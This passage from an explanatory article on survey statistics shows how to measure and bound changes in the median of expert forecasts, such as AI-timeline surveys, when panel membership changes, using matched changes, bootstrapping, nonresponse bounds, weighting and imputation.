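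Linked forecasts can also drift. In the next example, experts P, Q and R answer every round and never change their minds. S and T move their forecasts earlier in round 2, miss round 3, and return to their original views by round 4.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Q | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| R | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
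| S | 2060 | 2045 | – | 2060 |
| T | 2070 | 2040 | – | 2070 |
| **Median of all answers** | **2050** | **2040** | **2040** | **2050** |
| Matched change from previous round | – | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Linked change since round 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

All five experts give the same answers in round 4 as in round 1, so the ordinary full-sample median correctly shows no change, but the more elaborate linked series shows a fall of ten years. The linked series includes S and T's move to earlier dates, because they answered rounds 1 and 2, but misses their move back, because they were absent in round 3. If S and T repeated this pattern, the linked series would fall by another ten years each time.

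Shoppers can cause much the same problem in price data. People stock up when a product is on sale, and when its price returns to normal they buy less than usual until their supplies run out. The chained index then gives the price cut more weight than the price rise that reverses it, and tends to drift downwards.

Drift can also occur without any change in membership if the analyst links the wrong statistic. Cage repeats an example by the economist Gregory Kurtzon, in which two goods have equal shares of spending and their prices alternate between $1 and $2, so that each period one price doubles and the other halves. The average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so an index that averages these ratios shows 25% inflation every period, even though both prices return to their starting values every two periods.

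Linking median revisions can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that in each new round two of three experts move their forecasts five years earlier and the third moves ten years later, with each expert taking one turn as the third. After three rounds of revisions, all three are back where they started, but the median revision was −5 years each time, so the linked total is a fall of 15 years. Matched changes in the median avoid this error when the same people answer throughout, because the medians in between cancel out and the linked total equals the direct comparison. Analysts should therefore link matched changes in the median and show median revisions separately, for one pair of rounds at a time.

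Drift can be small. Using US price data from December 1999 to December 2017, Cage estimated that it added 0.11 percent to price change in the national chained index, although some narrower categories drifted more. The amount of drift also depends on the formula, and a monthly chained index of an older type drifted substantially. Chaining works best when prices and spending follow smooth trends and worst when they bounce up and down. Linked forecasts should likewise be more reliable when experts revise steadily in one direction than when they react to each new AI system and later change back.

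Cage tested for drift by comparing the chained index with a direct one, and by adding an artificial final period identical to the first to see whether the index returned to its starting value. Survey analysts can make the first comparison using people who answered both the first and last rounds, even if they skipped rounds in between. If these people's direct matched change is far from the linked total, a likely cause is that people revised their forecasts while absent. Those who answered both rounds may also be unusual, particularly after many years.

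### Whom do the stayers represent?

The matched change describes only the stayers, which is its main limit. When newcomers alone move the median of a growing field, the matched change is zero. That is right for the stayers but misleading for anyone who wants to know what people in the field now believe. The problem grows with the time between rounds, because everyone who answered a survey ten years ago has known the field for at least ten years.

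The stayers' matched change is informative about other experts if both groups revised their forecasts by similar amounts, even if their views differ. If the stayers expect a milestone ten years later than everyone else, but all experts bring their forecasts forward by five years, the matched change is still −5. Clements compared the accuracy of people joining and leaving the SPF with that of other members, but this does not show how far they revised, because leavers have no later forecast and joiners have no earlier one. Engelberg and colleagues also consider the change among everyone who answered either round, but calculating it requires an assumption about how far the missing answers could differ from the ones people gave.

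The 2019 survey questioned both ESPAI's 2016 respondents and other AI researchers. The repeat respondents' combined forecast date was fourteen years later than in 2016, while the other researchers' answers were close to the original ones. The difference may be due to chance, but anyone relying on the repeat respondents alone would have concluded that AI researchers had become much more sceptical.

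Members who miss a round and then return offer a partial check. An analyst can compare how much their answers changed across the gap with how much regular respondents revised theirs over the same period. If the changes are similar, it is more plausible that the stayers' matched change also holds for other absent members, although those who never return may still differ.

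## How uncertain is a measured change in the median?

If a survey had reached a different 100 experts, the median would probably have been a little earlier or later. This *sampling error* can make two rounds differ even when opinion in the field has not changed, but it shrinks as surveys get larger. Larger surveys do not reduce the uncertainty caused by missing answers. If the people who ignore a survey hold different views from those who reply, a survey with 10,000 respondents can be as far from the truth as one with 100.

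### Sampling error

Suppose half the experts in a large field expect a milestone by 2045 and the other half expect it later. A random sample of 100 might by chance contain 45 who expect it by 2045 and 55 who expect it later. The sample median is then five answers past 2045. If about two answers fall in each year around that date, the sample median is about 2.5 years too late.

The *density*, f, is the share of answers per year at a given date, which is 0.02 per year in this example. In random samples of n people, the share above the true median has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 5%, or five people, when n is 100. Dividing by the density converts that share into years. The *standard error* of the median, or the typical size of its sampling error, is therefore about 1/(2f√n), or 2.5 years here. In *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians*, Labo (2024) uses a 1966 theorem by the statistician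 R. R. Bahadur to derive this formula and a matching result for several medians from the same people.

A change between rounds contains the errors of two medians. If nobody answered both rounds, the errors are independent and their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up. If some people answered both, the errors partly cancel, because a stayer who is more sceptical than the field tends to pull both medians later. The variance of the change is approximately

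1/(4n₁f₁²) + 1/(4n₂f₂²) − 2m(P − ¼)/(n₁n₂f₁f₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents in the two rounds, m is the number of stayers, and f₁ and f₂ are the densities at the two medians. P is the share of stayers whose forecasts were below the median both times. If people's positions in the two rounds were unrelated, P would be a quarter and the last term would be zero. Labo's result applies when everyone answers in both rounds. When only some do, the last term counts only the m stayers, because the sampling errors in different people's answers are independent.

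Suppose each round has 100 respondents, the density is 0.02 per year in both rounds, and P is 0.40. The first two terms are then 6.25 each. With no stayers, the variance is 12.5 and the standard error is about 3.5 years. With 60 stayers, the last term subtracts 4.5, so the variance is 8 and the standard error is about 2.8 years. If the analyst uses only those 60 people, the variance is 10.4 + 10.4 − 12.5, or about 8.3, and the standard error is about 2.9 years.

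By the usual 95% standard, a change in the median has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a panel of 100 experts, that is about five and a half years if 60 of them answered both surveys, or seven years if none did. A four-year shift would be too small in either case.

Government statisticians make similar calculations, because many labour and poverty surveys replace part of their sample each round. In *Variance Estimation of Change in Poverty Rates*, Oguz Alper and Berger (2015) warn that changes between rounds may mislead readers who ignore sampling variation. They also note that the standard error of a change depends on the correlation between the two estimates. Overlapping samples usually make that correlation positive, so an analyst who ignores the overlap usually gets an interval that is too wide (*Chapter 7 Covariance Matrix*).

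### Are stayers alone more precise?

The matched change uses fewer people than the full-sample change, but it benefits more from the similarity between each person's two answers. When the density is the same in both rounds, the variance of the matched change simplifies to (1 − 2P)/(mf²), where 1 − 2P is the share of stayers who crossed from one side of the median to the other. If few people cross, the matched change is very precise even in a small group.

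The next table keeps the 100 respondents per round, the 60 stayers and the density of 0.02, and varies only P.

| P | Stayers who crossed the median | Standard error, full sample | Standard error, stayers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 40% | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.40 | 20% | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.45 | 10% | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |

The quantity 4P − 1 is a kind of correlation called Blomqvist's beta, which *Copulas from Order Statistics* (2014) describes as a widely used measure. When P is 0.40, this correlation is 0.6. With 60 stayers out of 100, the matched change becomes the more precise of the two once the correlation exceeds about 0.63.

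The SPF's inflation forecasts seem to be well below that level. Forecasters' ranks one year apart had a correlation of 0.32, which would imply a P of about 0.30 if the forecasts were bivariate normal. With about 34 respondents per round and 25 stayers, the matched change would then have a standard error about an eighth larger than the full-sample change. For the SPF, the matched change is therefore slightly less precise, but it keeps turnover out of the comparison.

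The density of answers at the median, f, has a larger effect than any of this. If answers are twice as spread out around the median, so that f is 0.01 instead of 0.02, every standard error in the table doubles, and it takes four times as many respondents to get back to the original precision. Experts disagree widely about AI timelines, so estimating their median forecast precisely takes a large sample.

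The matched change has no sampling error if it describes only the 60 people who answered twice. The sampling error of 2.9 years applies only if the change is meant to describe a larger group and the 60 are effectively a random draw from it.

### Resampling whole people

Density is hard to estimate from a modest number of answers, so analysts often use the *bootstrap* instead of the formula. The analyst lists everyone who answered either round, along with all the answers each person gave. The analyst then draws people from this list at random with replacement, so the same person can be drawn more than once, until the new list is as long as the original. The analyst calculates both medians and the change between them from the new list, then repeats the process thousands of times. The standard deviation of these changes estimates the standard error, and the range containing the middle 95% of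 them serves as a confidence interval.

Each draw has to include all of a person's answers. Resampling each round's answers separately would break the link between a stayer's two forecasts, and in the example above would give a standard error of about 3.5 years instead of 2.8. Resampling people rather than answers also works for quantities that have no convenient formula, such as the joiner effect or a linked series over many rounds.

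In the example with seven experts, one draw might produce A, B twice, D, E, F and G. The round 1 answers are then 2030, 2035, 2035, 2060 and 2080, and the round 2 answers are 2030, 2032, 2035, 2035 and 2038. The median is 2035 in both rounds, so the change is zero. Another draw might produce A, C twice, D, E and F twice. Its medians are 2045 and 2032, a change of −13. The reported change of −10 is evidently very sensitive to who is in the sample.

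The matched change, by contrast, is zero in every draw that includes a stayer, because A, B and C all repeated their forecasts. The bootstrap therefore gives a standard error of zero. This is not credible for experts in general, because resampling can only reuse revisions that the survey recorded, and three people are too few to show what revisions are possible.

Medians are awkward to bootstrap even with somewhat larger samples. With an odd number of respondents, the median of each resample is always one of the original answers, so the results take only a few values and depend heavily on the gaps between answers near the middle. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) shows this with samples of 15, but calls the interval formed from the middle 95% of the results "not bad" and finds that the method works acceptably in large samples. A *smoothed* bootstrap fills in the gaps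 by drawing from a smooth curve fitted to the answers.

### Answers heaped on round years

Many people who forecast a distant event give a round year, such as 2040 or 2050. This heaping makes both the formula and the bootstrap less reliable, and a larger sample does not necessarily help.

The formula uses the density at the median, but when answers are heaped, the estimated density depends on how many years the analyst counts over. Suppose 30 of 100 respondents answer exactly 2050, which is also the median, and nobody else gives a date within five years of it. Counting only the answers in 2050 gives a density of 0.30 per year and a standard error of about two months for the median. Counting over the ten years around 2050 gives a density of 0.03 per year and a standard error of 1.7 years.

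Jentsch and Leucht (2015), in *Bootstrapping sample quantiles of discrete data*, use a fair coin to show how the bootstrap can fail. In survey terms, if exactly half of a field answers 2040 and the other half 2050, the median of a random sample with an odd number of people is equally likely to be either year, however large the sample. A good bootstrap would show this even split, but the share of resamples with a median of 2040 is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One analyst might find a median of 2040 in 97% of resamples while another, with a different sample, finds 2050 in 97%, and both would be far too confident.

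One remedy is to resample fewer people than the survey had. Jentsch and Leucht prove that this works for their coin example if the number drawn grows with the sample but becomes an ever smaller fraction of it. In one illustration they draw 464 observations from a sample of 10,000. The remedy still fails if the analyst measures each resampled median as a distance from the original sample's median, as many standard confidence intervals do.

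Another remedy replaces the ordinary median with one that moves gradually. The statistician Emanuel Parzen proposed the *mid-distribution function*, F(x) − 0.5p(x), where F(x) is the share of answers at or before year x and p(x) is the share at exactly x. It counts all answers before year x and half of those at x. *SILENT* (2025), a paper on an unrelated problem in software security, uses this definition and connects the values at successive answers with straight lines. The mid-median is the date at which the resulting curve reaches 50%.

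In this invented example, 6 of 100 people move their forecasts from 2050 to 2040 and everyone else stays put.

| Answer | Respondents in round 1 | Respondents in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 | 20 |
| 2040 | 25 | 31 |
| 2050 | 30 | 24 |
| 2060 | 25 | 25 |
| **Ordinary median** | **2050** | **2040** |
| **Mid-median** | **2046.4** | **2045.3** |

In round 1, the mid-distribution function is 32.5% at 2040 (the 20% who answered 2030 plus half of the 25% who answered 2040) and 60% at 2050. Linear interpolation puts the mid-median, the point where the function reaches 50%, at about 2046. Six people's revisions move the ordinary median by ten years but the mid-median by about one.

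*Asymptotic properties of sample quantiles of discrete distributions* shows that using mid-medians restores the usual bell-shaped sampling error, except where the mid-distribution curve has a kink. The kinks occur at the answers, so a mid-median that falls exactly on an answer such as 2040 or 2050 is still a problem. Jentsch and Leucht recommend the smaller draws in that case too.

Organisers can avoid most of these difficulties by reporting the share of respondents who expect the milestone by a fixed date. In the table above, the share expecting it by 2045 rises from 45% to 51%. An ordinary bootstrap works well for a share, and if the date is halfway between two popular answers, small revisions to the answers clustered around either one don't affect the share.

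### What could the missing answers change?

Standard errors and bootstraps assume that respondents are like a random sample of the people of interest. Engelberg and colleagues give no standard errors for the SPF because nobody knows enough about how its members come to join the panel or skip a round. They consider conventional statistical analysis "meaningless in this context" without that knowledge.

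A standard error is useful as a first check on a change in the median. If random sampling alone would often produce a change as large as the one measured, there is little reason to look for another explanation. But a small standard error is not evidence that the people who did not reply agree with those who did.

The economist Charles Manski, one of Engelberg's co-authors, developed a way to handle missing answers without assuming anything about them. The analyst calculates the median twice, first as if every nonrespondent had given an earlier date than any respondent, and then as if they had all given a later one. The median for everyone surveyed must lie between the two results. Vazquez Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest (2001), in *Nonparametric Bounds in the Presence of Item Nonresponse, Unfolding Brackets, and Anchoring*, credit Manski with showing that such bounds hold for quantiles whatever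 the reasons for the missing answers.

If 80 of 100 invited experts reply, the median of all 100 is roughly the 50th answer from earliest to latest. If the 20 missing experts would all have given very early dates, that answer is the 30th of the 80 received, or their 37.5th percentile. If they would all have given very late dates, it is the 50th of the 80, or the 62.5th percentile. In general, if a share r replies, the median of everyone invited lies between the quantiles (r − ½)/r and 1/(2r) of the observed answers. The last column of the table shows what this means in years if respondents' forecasts are spread evenly over 50 years (a density of 0.02 per year).

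| Share that replies | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44th percentile | 56th percentile | 5.6 years |
| 80% | 37.5th percentile | 62.5th percentile | 12.5 years |
| 70% | 29th percentile | 71st percentile | 21.4 years |
| 60% | 17th percentile | 83rd percentile | 33.3 years |

If fewer than half reply, the median has no bound, because the missing majority could put it anywhere. ESPAI's response rates have been well below half.

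If 80% reply in each round, each median could be up to 6.25 years too early or too late, so the change between two rounds could be wrong by up to 12.5 years in either direction. If the reported shift is ten years earlier, the true shift could be anything from 22.5 years earlier to 2.5 years later. Increasing the number of respondents from 100 to 10,000 per round, with the same proportion of stayers, would cut the standard error from 2.8 years to 0.28 but would not change these bounds.

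Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, compare the uncertainty from missing responses with sampling error. In 1979, the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth set out to interview a random sample of 6,812 young people. In 1991 it had employment data for 5,556 of them, of whom 78.0% were working. The rate for the whole sample would have been 63.6% if none of the missing people had a job and 82.1% if all of them did. These limits are about 18 percentage points apart, while the standard error of each is only about half a point. Applying the same arithmetic to the share of experts who expect a milestone by each possible date gives bounds on the median.

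Horowitz and Manski conclude that non-response is the larger problem unless a survey is quite small or nearly everybody replies. They note that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reached the same conclusion in 1954 about Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour, and that later researchers did not take up the idea.

The bounds also depend on who counts as missing. Of the 6,812 people, 701 never gave even a first interview. Researchers often leave such people out, which here cuts the share of missing answers from 18.4% to 9.1% and narrows the range to between 70.9% and 80.0%. The narrower range is correct only for people who agreed to take part at the start. Similarly, a forecasting panel may report a 90% response rate among its members even though a much larger number of people declined to join.

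Organisers can narrow the bounds by asking non-respondents an easier question. Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues studied household surveys in which people who would not state an amount, such as their savings, could instead say whether it was above or below a given figure. Suppose that the 80 experts who replied have a median of 2040, and that 10 of the 20 who did not reply will say whether they expect the milestone by 2040. If 6 say yes and 4 say no, the median of all 100 lies between early 2036 and mid-2042, a range half as wide as before. The year in the question may influence the answers, but one short follow-up question could narrow the bounds more than hundreds of extra invitations would.

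### People seen in only one round

Most panel surveys have more information about missing people than these bounds use. They record a leaver's earlier forecast and a joiner's later one. Engelberg and colleagues use the known forecast to bound the missing one. Their method estimates the change in the median for everyone who answered at least one of the two rounds, which is a fixed group.

The analyst has to choose the largest plausible revision in each direction between the rounds. If nobody in the example with seven experts changed their answer by more than five years either way, D, who answered 2060 in round 1 and then left, would have answered between 2055 and 2065 in round 2, and E between 2075 and 2085. F, who joined with an answer of 2032, would have answered between 2027 and 2037 in round 1, and G between 2033 and 2043.

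D's and E's forecasts are later than the other five experts' wherever they fall in these ranges, so the round 2 median for all seven is 2038. The round 1 median depends on F's and G's earlier forecasts. If those were the latest dates the limit allows, 2037 and 2043, the round 1 median is 2043 and the change is −5 years. If they were the earliest, 2027 and 2033, the median is 2035 and the change is +3 years. The change for the seven experts is therefore between five years earlier and three years later. The reported change of −10 years cannot be right for this group unless someone's forecast moved by more than five years.

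The result depends on the limit, so an analyst should try several.

| Largest revision allowed, either way | Change in the median of all seven |
|---|---|
| 2 years | −2 to +2 |
| 5 years | −5 to +3 |
| 10 years | −7 to +3 |
| 16 years | −10 to +3 |
| 20 years | −14 to +3 |
| No limit | −28 to +3 |

The reported fall of ten years is possible only if the limit is at least 16 years, which means accepting that F, who now says 2032, may have said 2048 a year ago. Even with no limit, the range is finite, because five of the seven experts answered in each round and two missing answers can move a median only so far.

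Engelberg and colleagues calculated these bounds for the SPF's inflation forecasts from 1992 to 2006. The full-sample change was inside the bounds in every year, for both the median forecast and the median interquartile range. They call this "an empirical finding, not a logical necessity", and the example of the seven experts shows why. The finding is only weak support for the full-sample change, because the same bounds contain many other values and, for uncertainty in particular, the full-sample change sometimes had the opposite sign to the matched change.

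### How to defend a limit

How useful the bounds are depends on the limits chosen, which cannot be checked against the missing answers. Engelberg and colleagues assume that every missing revision falls between the largest downward and largest upward revisions among people who answered both rounds. They argue that differences between forecasters persist over time, so individual forecasts should not change too much between rounds.

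The argument from persistence is more convincing for uncertainty than for the median forecast, since forecasters' ranks on the median were only loosely related to their ranks a year later. The stayers' revisions are stronger evidence because they show how far people moved in response to the same news. They also allow asymmetric limits. If an impressive new AI system had led stayers to move their forecasts anywhere from eight years earlier to one year later, applying the same limits to the seven experts would give a range of −7 to +1.

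Limits based on the stayers' most extreme revisions can be too narrow or too wide. A, B and C did not revise, so the rule would set both limits at zero and put the change for all seven experts at exactly zero, based on only three people. In a large panel, a single stayer who moves from 2040 to "never" removes any upper limit on revisions, even if nobody else moved by more than five years. An analyst could instead use the range that covers 95% of stayers' revisions, but this assumes that the missing people include no such outliers.

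The time between rounds also matters. Five years might be a generous limit for two rounds of LEAP a month apart, but it is hardly generous for the first two rounds of ESPAI, which were six years apart. The revisions of people who return after missing a round can serve as a check, as they can for the matched change.

None of this helps with people who never answered, because they have no earlier or later forecast to start from. An analyst can instead assume a limit on how much their answers would differ from those of respondents. Kline and Santos (2010), in *Sensitivity to Missing Data Assumptions*, measure this difference by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of missing and observed answers. If 40% of respondents and 60% of non-respondents expect a milestone by 2045, and the gap is no larger at any other date, the distance is 20 percentage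 points. Kline and Santos use this measure to test whether conclusions about US earnings hold under increasing departures from the assumption that answers are missing at random. If the distance is assumed to be zero, the bounds become a single estimate.

The same approach can show what it would take to overturn a reported change. Suppose the respondents' median falls from 2050 to 2040, the density of their forecasts near the median is 0.02 per year, and the median of everyone invited stays at 2045. Then 40% of respondents expect the milestone by 2045 in round 1, and 60% do in round 2. If 80% of those invited reply each time, the share of non-respondents who expect it by 2045 must have fallen from 90% to 10%. The worst-case bounds allow this, but few people would believe it, so the reported change is good evidence that opinion moved towards earlier dates.

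If only 20% reply, the published median could fall by ten years with no overall change among the people invited. The share among non-respondents would only need to have fallen from 52.5% to 47.5%, which could easily happen.

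## When can weighting or filling in missing answers make rounds comparable?

When most people do not reply, bounds calculated without assumptions about the missing answers are too wide to use. An analyst willing to make assumptions can get a single estimate, either by weighting some respondents more than others or by filling in the answers that nonrespondents would probably have given. Both methods produce a number whether or not their assumptions hold, so the estimate is only as credible as those assumptions.

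### Weighting groups to a fixed mix

A *weighted median* counts some respondents more than others. The analyst sorts the answers by date, adds up their weights starting from the earliest, and stops at the answer where the running total passes half of the total weight. If three experts answer 2030, 2040 and 2060, the ordinary median is 2040. If the third expert has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the total weight is 5 and half of it is 2.5. The running total is 2 at 2040 and 5 at 2060, so the weighted median is 2060.

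Weights can correct for a change in the mix of groups that reply. In an invented example, 100 experts answer each round. Round 1 has 80 academics and 20 industry researchers, and round 2 has 40 academics and 60 industry researchers. Views within each group do not change.

| Answer | Academics | Industry | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% | 40% | 16 | 28 | 16 |
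| 2045 | 30% | 30% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2055 | 30% | 20% | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| 2065 | 30% | 10% | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| **Median** | **2055** | **2045** | **2055** | **2045** | **2055** |

The published median falls by ten years only because industry researchers make up a larger share of the panel in round 2. To restore round 1's mix, the analyst gives each academic in round 2 a weight of 80/40, or 2, and each industry researcher a weight of 20/60, or one third. The weighted median is 2055, the same as in round 1.

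Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on 40 academics. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 60, so the weighted median is about as precise as an unweighted median from 60 people.

Any fixed mix would show no change in this example, but the choice matters when one group revises more than the other. Suppose the share of industry researchers expecting the milestone by 2045 had risen from 70% to 90%, while the academics' share stayed at 40%. The overall share would rise by 4 percentage points with round 1's mix and by 12 with round 2's. An analyst should choose the mix before seeing the results, or report both figures.

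Weighting every round to the same mix of groups shows whether views within the groups have moved. To track opinion in the whole field, the analyst should instead weight each round to the field's actual make-up at the time, so that a real shift of experts from universities to companies still affects the result.

The groups used for weighting also have to be relevant to the forecasts. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, warn that adjusting for demographic traits alone is unlikely to correct for people leaving a panel. Weighting an AI survey by age and country would help little if the people who stopped answering differed from those who stayed mainly in how soon they expected human-level AI.

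### Weighting stayers by their chance of staying

Panel organisers can use past answers as well as demographics to estimate each member's chance of staying, then weight each stayer by one divided by that chance. A stayer with a 40% chance gets a weight of 2.5, representing themselves and one and a half similar people who left.

In the next example, 100 experts answer round 1, and half of them expect the milestone by 2045. The sceptics, who expect it later, are less likely to stay on the panel.

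| Answer in round 1 | Experts | Stayers | Weight | Stayers who say "by 2045" in round 2 | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2045 | 50 | 40 | 1.25 | 36 | 45 |
| Later | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | | **40** | **55** |

In both rounds, 40 of the 60 stayers expected the milestone by 2045, so a matched comparison shows no change. But the weighted share rises from 50% to 55%. Sceptics changed their minds more often than the others, but few of them stayed, so the unweighted comparison understates the move towards earlier dates.

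With real data, the analyst would usually use a regression to estimate each person's chance of staying from several factors, such as their past forecasts, how unsure they were, and how often they had answered before. Very small estimates cause trouble because someone with an estimated 5% chance of staying counts as 20 people, so a single odd answer from them can move the result.

### When people who look alike are not alike

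The weighted figure of 55% is correct only if the missing answers are missing at random. In the example, this means that leavers would have split in round 2 the same way as stayers who gave the same round 1 answer. Of the 10 leavers who had said "by 2045", 9 would have said so again, and of the 30 sceptical leavers, 6 would have switched to that answer. Treating the matched change as the change for all 100 experts requires a stronger assumption, that staying in the panel is unrelated to an expert's views. Deng and colleagues suspect that researchers who drop incomplete respondents usually make this assumption for convenience.

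The missing-at-random assumption can easily fail within a group. Suppose that all the sceptics who had changed their minds replied because they were eager to say so, while the 30 sceptics who left had not changed theirs. Then 45 people in the first group and only 4 in the second expect the milestone by 2045. The true share is 49%, so opinion moved slightly towards later dates, but the weighted estimate shows a move towards earlier ones. The recorded answers would be the same whether or not the assumption held, so no analysis of the panel alone could show whether it did.

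### Testing the assumption with a fresh sample

Organisers can test for selective leaving by putting the same questions to a new random sample, called a *refreshment sample*, at the time of a later round. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 1998) shows how much organisers can learn from such a sample about who leaves. If the panel began as a random sample of the field and its missing answers are missing at random, about 55% of the new sample should expect the milestone by 2045. A result near 49% would suggest that people who left differ from similar people who stayed.

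The test needs large samples. With 100 panel members, the weighted share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a six-point gap could easily be due to chance, however large the fresh sample was. With 1,000 people in the panel and 1,000 in the fresh sample, the gap's standard error is about 2.5 points, so a six-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparing the fresh sample with round 1 is enough to show how opinion in the field has moved. To find out how many individuals changed their minds as well, Hirano and colleagues combine the fresh sample with the panel. For yes-or-no answers, their model of the chance of staying is

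log(p / (1 − p)) = α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>Y<sub>2</sub>

Here p is the chance of staying, and Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> are 1 if the person expects the milestone by 2045 in rounds 1 and 2 respectively, and 0 otherwise. If α<sub>2</sub> is zero, staying depends only on the round 1 answer, and the missing answers are missing at random. If it is not zero, staying depends on the round 2 answer, which the leavers never gave. The panel alone cannot show whether α<sub>2</sub> is zero, but the fresh sample supplies the missing share of the whole population that now gives each answer.

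The model assumes that particular combinations of answers, such as being a sceptic who changed their mind, have no separate effect on who stays, and the data cannot show whether this is true. The assumption fails in the example with a true share of 49%, because every sceptic who changed their mind stayed. To match that share, nine of the 40 leavers must expect the milestone by 2045. All nine had already said so in round 1, but the model would count about two of them as sceptics who changed their minds. It would get the field's overall share right but put the number of sceptics who changed their minds at about six instead of four.

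Deng and colleagues tested the model of Hirano and colleagues on 500 simulated surveys, each with 10,000 panel members and 5,000 fresh respondents. Whether panel members stayed depended on their answers in both rounds. One quantity they estimated was, in effect, the chance that a person who said no in the first round says yes in the second, which was truly about 57%. Assuming that answers were missing at random gave an average estimate of about 63%, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. The model of Hirano and colleagues gave 57%, and its intervals contained the true value in 98% of the simulations. Its estimate fell to about 53% when staying also depended on a combination of the two answers. Deng and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values for this missing term to see whether the conclusion holds. *Testing selection on observables in parametric models with refreshment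 samples* (2026) addresses the related problem of testing whether recorded traits are enough to explain who leaves.

A fresh sample has to be close to random, which is hard to achieve with busy experts. If only 15% of those invited reply, they may be the same kind of people who stay in panels. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that substitutes for missing respondents tend to resemble the people who responded rather than the people they replace. The fresh sample must also come from the original population. In a fast-growing field such as AI, organisers would have to separate people who were in the field in round 1 from those who have entered since.

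### Filling in a missing forecast

Some people are usually a few years more sceptical than the rest of their panel. An analyst can use this to predict a missing answer, with the model

y<sub>it</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>it</sub>

Here y<sub>it</sub> is person i's forecast in round t, δ<sub>t</sub> is the general level of forecasts in that round, α<sub>i</sub> is the person's usual distance from that level, and e<sub>it</sub> is the remainder. Economists call α<sub>i</sub> a *forecaster fixed effect*. The analyst estimates the levels and distances together, so a round does not appear more sceptical just because more sceptics answered it. The prediction for a missing answer is δ<sub>t</sub> + α<sub>i</sub>.

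Suppose A, B and C answer 2030, 2040 and 2050 in round 1. In round 2, A and B answer 2026 and 2036, and C is missing. The ordinary median falls by nine years, from 2040 to 2031. The model's estimate for C is 2046, which makes the round 2 median 2036, a fall of four years and the same as the matched change for A and B. With only two rounds, the method adds little to a matched comparison because it assumes that people who left would have revised their answers by the average amount of those who stayed. It is more useful over many rounds, when the analyst can use several answers from each person to estimate their usual distance from the panel.

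Engelberg and colleagues note that fixed effects could fill the gaps in the SPF, but they do not try it because they know too little about why members are absent. The filled-in answers might also be poor, since members' relative positions on inflation changed a good deal from one year to the next. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that some members of the ECB's panel are relatively accurate in calm periods and others in volatile ones. This finding concerns accuracy rather than the level of the forecasts, but it is a reason to doubt that differences between members stay fixed when conditions change.

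A simpler method repeats each missing person's last answer. Deng and colleagues warn that this can cause substantial bias. Using it to compare two rounds means assuming that nobody who left changed their mind, which tends to make the measured change too small.

Any method that fills each gap with a single best guess also makes the results look too certain. Real forecasts scatter around the model's predictions, so a panel full of predicted values shows too much agreement, and the usual standard error treats guesses as if they were answers. *Multiple imputation* avoids this by drawing several plausible values for each gap. The analyst creates a number of completed datasets, m, calculates the change in the median in each one, and averages the results. The variance of that average is

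T = ū + (1 + 1/m)b

where ū is the average sampling variance within the datasets and b is the variance of the estimates between them. If five completed datasets give changes of −4, −6, −5, −8 and −2 years, the average is −5 and b is 5. If ū is 8, T is 8 + 1.2 × 5, or 14. The standard error is therefore about 3.7 years, compared with the 2.8 years that an analyst would report after treating one set of guesses as real answers.

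The formula can also overstate the uncertainty. Deng and colleagues found this when they used a fresh sample to help fill in missing answers but left that sample out of the final analysis. For one quantity in their simulations, the formula gave an average variance of 0.0034, but the true variance was 0.0018.

Drawing several values still requires the missing-at-random assumption, which most standard software makes. An analyst can check how much the result depends on this assumption by moving all the filled-in forecasts a few years earlier or later and recalculating the median. Readers should know if a shift of two years would remove the reported change.

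### Getting accurate forecasts from a changing panel

Some economists who study changing panels have a different goal, which is to combine the members' answers into the most accurate forecast. In principle, better forecasters should get more weight. But estimating the best weights requires knowing how members' errors are correlated, and that is hard to estimate when many SPF members have rarely or never answered the same surveys.

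Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, compared several ways to handle this problem. One method fills the gaps in each member's record by assuming that a forecast is an underlying level plus noise, and that the level drifts randomly from quarter to quarter. The *expectation-maximisation algorithm* starts with rough guesses about the size of the noise and the drift, uses them to estimate the member's level in every quarter, and then uses those levels to improve the guesses. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. A member who forecast 2% inflation, missed a quarter and then forecast 3% would get a value of about 2.5% for the missing quarter.

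This method fills gaps only for members who return, so it cannot supply answers for people who have left for good or for anyone missing from the latest round. It also treats each member separately. If every other forecaster raised their forecast sharply in the missed quarter and lowered it again in the next, the absent member's filled-in value would not reflect this. That may matter little in a long series of forecasts, but it could distort a comparison involving that quarter.

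Capistrán and Timmermann's preferred method keeps the simple average of everyone who answered, Ȳ, and corrects it:

Ỹ = α + βȲ

They estimate α and β by regressing past outcomes on a constant and the average forecast. If α is −0.2 and β is 0.9, an average inflation forecast of 3% becomes 2.5%. The constant, α, corrects for forecasts that are regularly too high or too low, and the slope, β, corrects for forecasts that move too much or too little. In a refined version, they use the correction only when it fits past outcomes well enough to justify estimating two extra numbers.

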